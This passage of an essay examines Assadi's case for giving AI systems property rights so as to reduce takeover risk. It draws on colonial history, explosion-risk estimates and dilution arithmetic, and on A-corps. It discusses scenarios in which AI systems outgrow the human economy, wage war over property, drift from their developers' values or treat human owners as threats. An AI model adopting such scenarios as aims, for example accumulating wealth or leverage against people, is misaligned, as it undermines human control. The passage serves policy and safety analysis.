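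The Aztec nobility did better, at least at first. In 1526, a year after hanging the last Aztec emperor, Cuauhtémoc, Hernán Cortés granted Isabel Moctezuma, the daughter of an earlier emperor, the tribute and labour of the town of Tacuba. Some of her family's descendants received state pensions until 1934. But the historian Charles Gibson found that most native nobles gradually lost land, tribute and workers as the native population of the Valley of Mexico fell from about 1.5 million to 70,000, mostly because of disease.

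The Nizams, who ruled Hyderabad, kept their throne throughout British rule, though they lost some territory. India's army took over the state in 1948. The Nizam kept a large private fortune and, like other princes, received a guaranteed payment from the Indian government. India abolished those payments in 1971 by amending its constitution, so here too government payments were easier to take away than private property.

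British India also provides the best evidence for Assadi's argument, though he doesn't use it. From 1848 the British took over several states whose rulers had died without an heir the British would recognise. This alarmed other rulers and landowners, and some of them joined the great rebellion of 1857. The following year, Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and the British mostly stopped annexing their states. The fear among other owners had helped change British policy, but those owners had soldiers, and the British needed their help to govern millions of taxpayers.

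Across these cases, the conquered kept more when the conquerors needed them. The Spanish wanted native labour and tribute, and used native nobles to collect them. The British wanted allies who could keep order. Georgia's planters had enslaved workers and Tasmania's sheep farmers had convicts, so they wanted the land without the people on it. The historian Patrick Wolfe similarly distinguished colonies that exploited native labour from colonies that replaced native people. Owners who no longer produce would resemble the Cherokee and the Tasmanians because their labour would not be needed, which weakens Assadi's argument. Unlike those peoples, they would have started the legal system that AI systems joined.

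### The risk that would remain

Assadi doesn't think property rights would make people safe. On AXRP he guesses that the risk of human extinction, slavery or something similar is between 5% and 10% if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company behind *Life after work*.

He says his argument fails if one AI system, or a tightly coordinated society of them, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. It would need no trading partners, so it wouldn't care about frightening others. *The case for AI property rights* gives this a 5–10% chance of happening through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster.

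That estimate depends on *r*, the number of times software becomes twice as efficient when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Assadi thinks *r* has recently been about equally likely to be above or below 1. He lowers his estimate of the chance of an explosion because past progress also relied on more chips and data, which AI systems couldn't expand quickly enough. There is little evidence, and someone who trusted the raw estimate of *r* more would have to put the chance of failure much higher.

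In the good case, he still expects wars and revolutions, with some owners losing their property in them. The couple could be among those owners even if humanity as a whole did well.

### What AI ownership would cost

The main obstacle to dilution is that AI systems currently have no way to acquire a first share of wealth. Giving them property would remove it. If a tenth of all new wealth went to them, the human share would fall below half after the world's wealth had doubled 14 times, though people would still be about 8,000 times richer than at the start.

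In the comments on *AI rights for human safety*, a forum post about Salib and Goldstein's paper, one person asks whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Another replies that this depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in making some things, and also mentions cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards work that machines haven't made cheaper. Neither such an advantage nor cost disease would help people whose work nobody buys.

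Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property whatever the law says, because they will earn more and invest it. If he's right, refusing them rights would only delay the decline in people's share and add the risk of a war. But if people could keep full ownership of AI systems for centuries, granting rights would give away a great deal of wealth. At the upper end of his estimates, rights would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Someone who cared only about humanity's expected share of wealth should then favor rights if people would keep at least 89% (0.8 / 0.9) of what they would otherwise own. Most people would accept much less, because they care more about staying alive than about their share.

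Companies would also have less reason to build AI systems that could keep their own wages. Assadi thinks they would train systems that chose to hand over most of the money, so the law would reward companies for solving alignment. Filan objects that a company able to do that could probably train its systems to respect human property directly. Assadi answers that later generations of AI systems may drift from the values of the first, and he wants the property system in place before they do. He is also open to a compromise in which the developer keeps a stake in each system's earnings.

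*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a different arrangement called an "A-corp", a company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would legally own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The AI managers would look after its money and computing power because they would need both to pursue their goals, and a court could punish them by taking some away.

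A-corps would formally leave the human share at 100%, but the couple might own shares in companies whose decisions they couldn't follow. They already risk losing control in this way under ordinary AI managers. An A-corp's managers would also have less reason to protect property than in Assadi's version. They would want courts to protect the A-corp from outsiders, but they might see its human owners as the people most likely to take its money.

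If governments gave AI systems full property rights and this turned out badly, the rights would be hard to withdraw. If they took property back from some AI systems, all the others that owned property would learn that theirs was unsafe too. Governments would therefore have to keep a policy that had failed or risk the conflict that the rights were meant to prevent.
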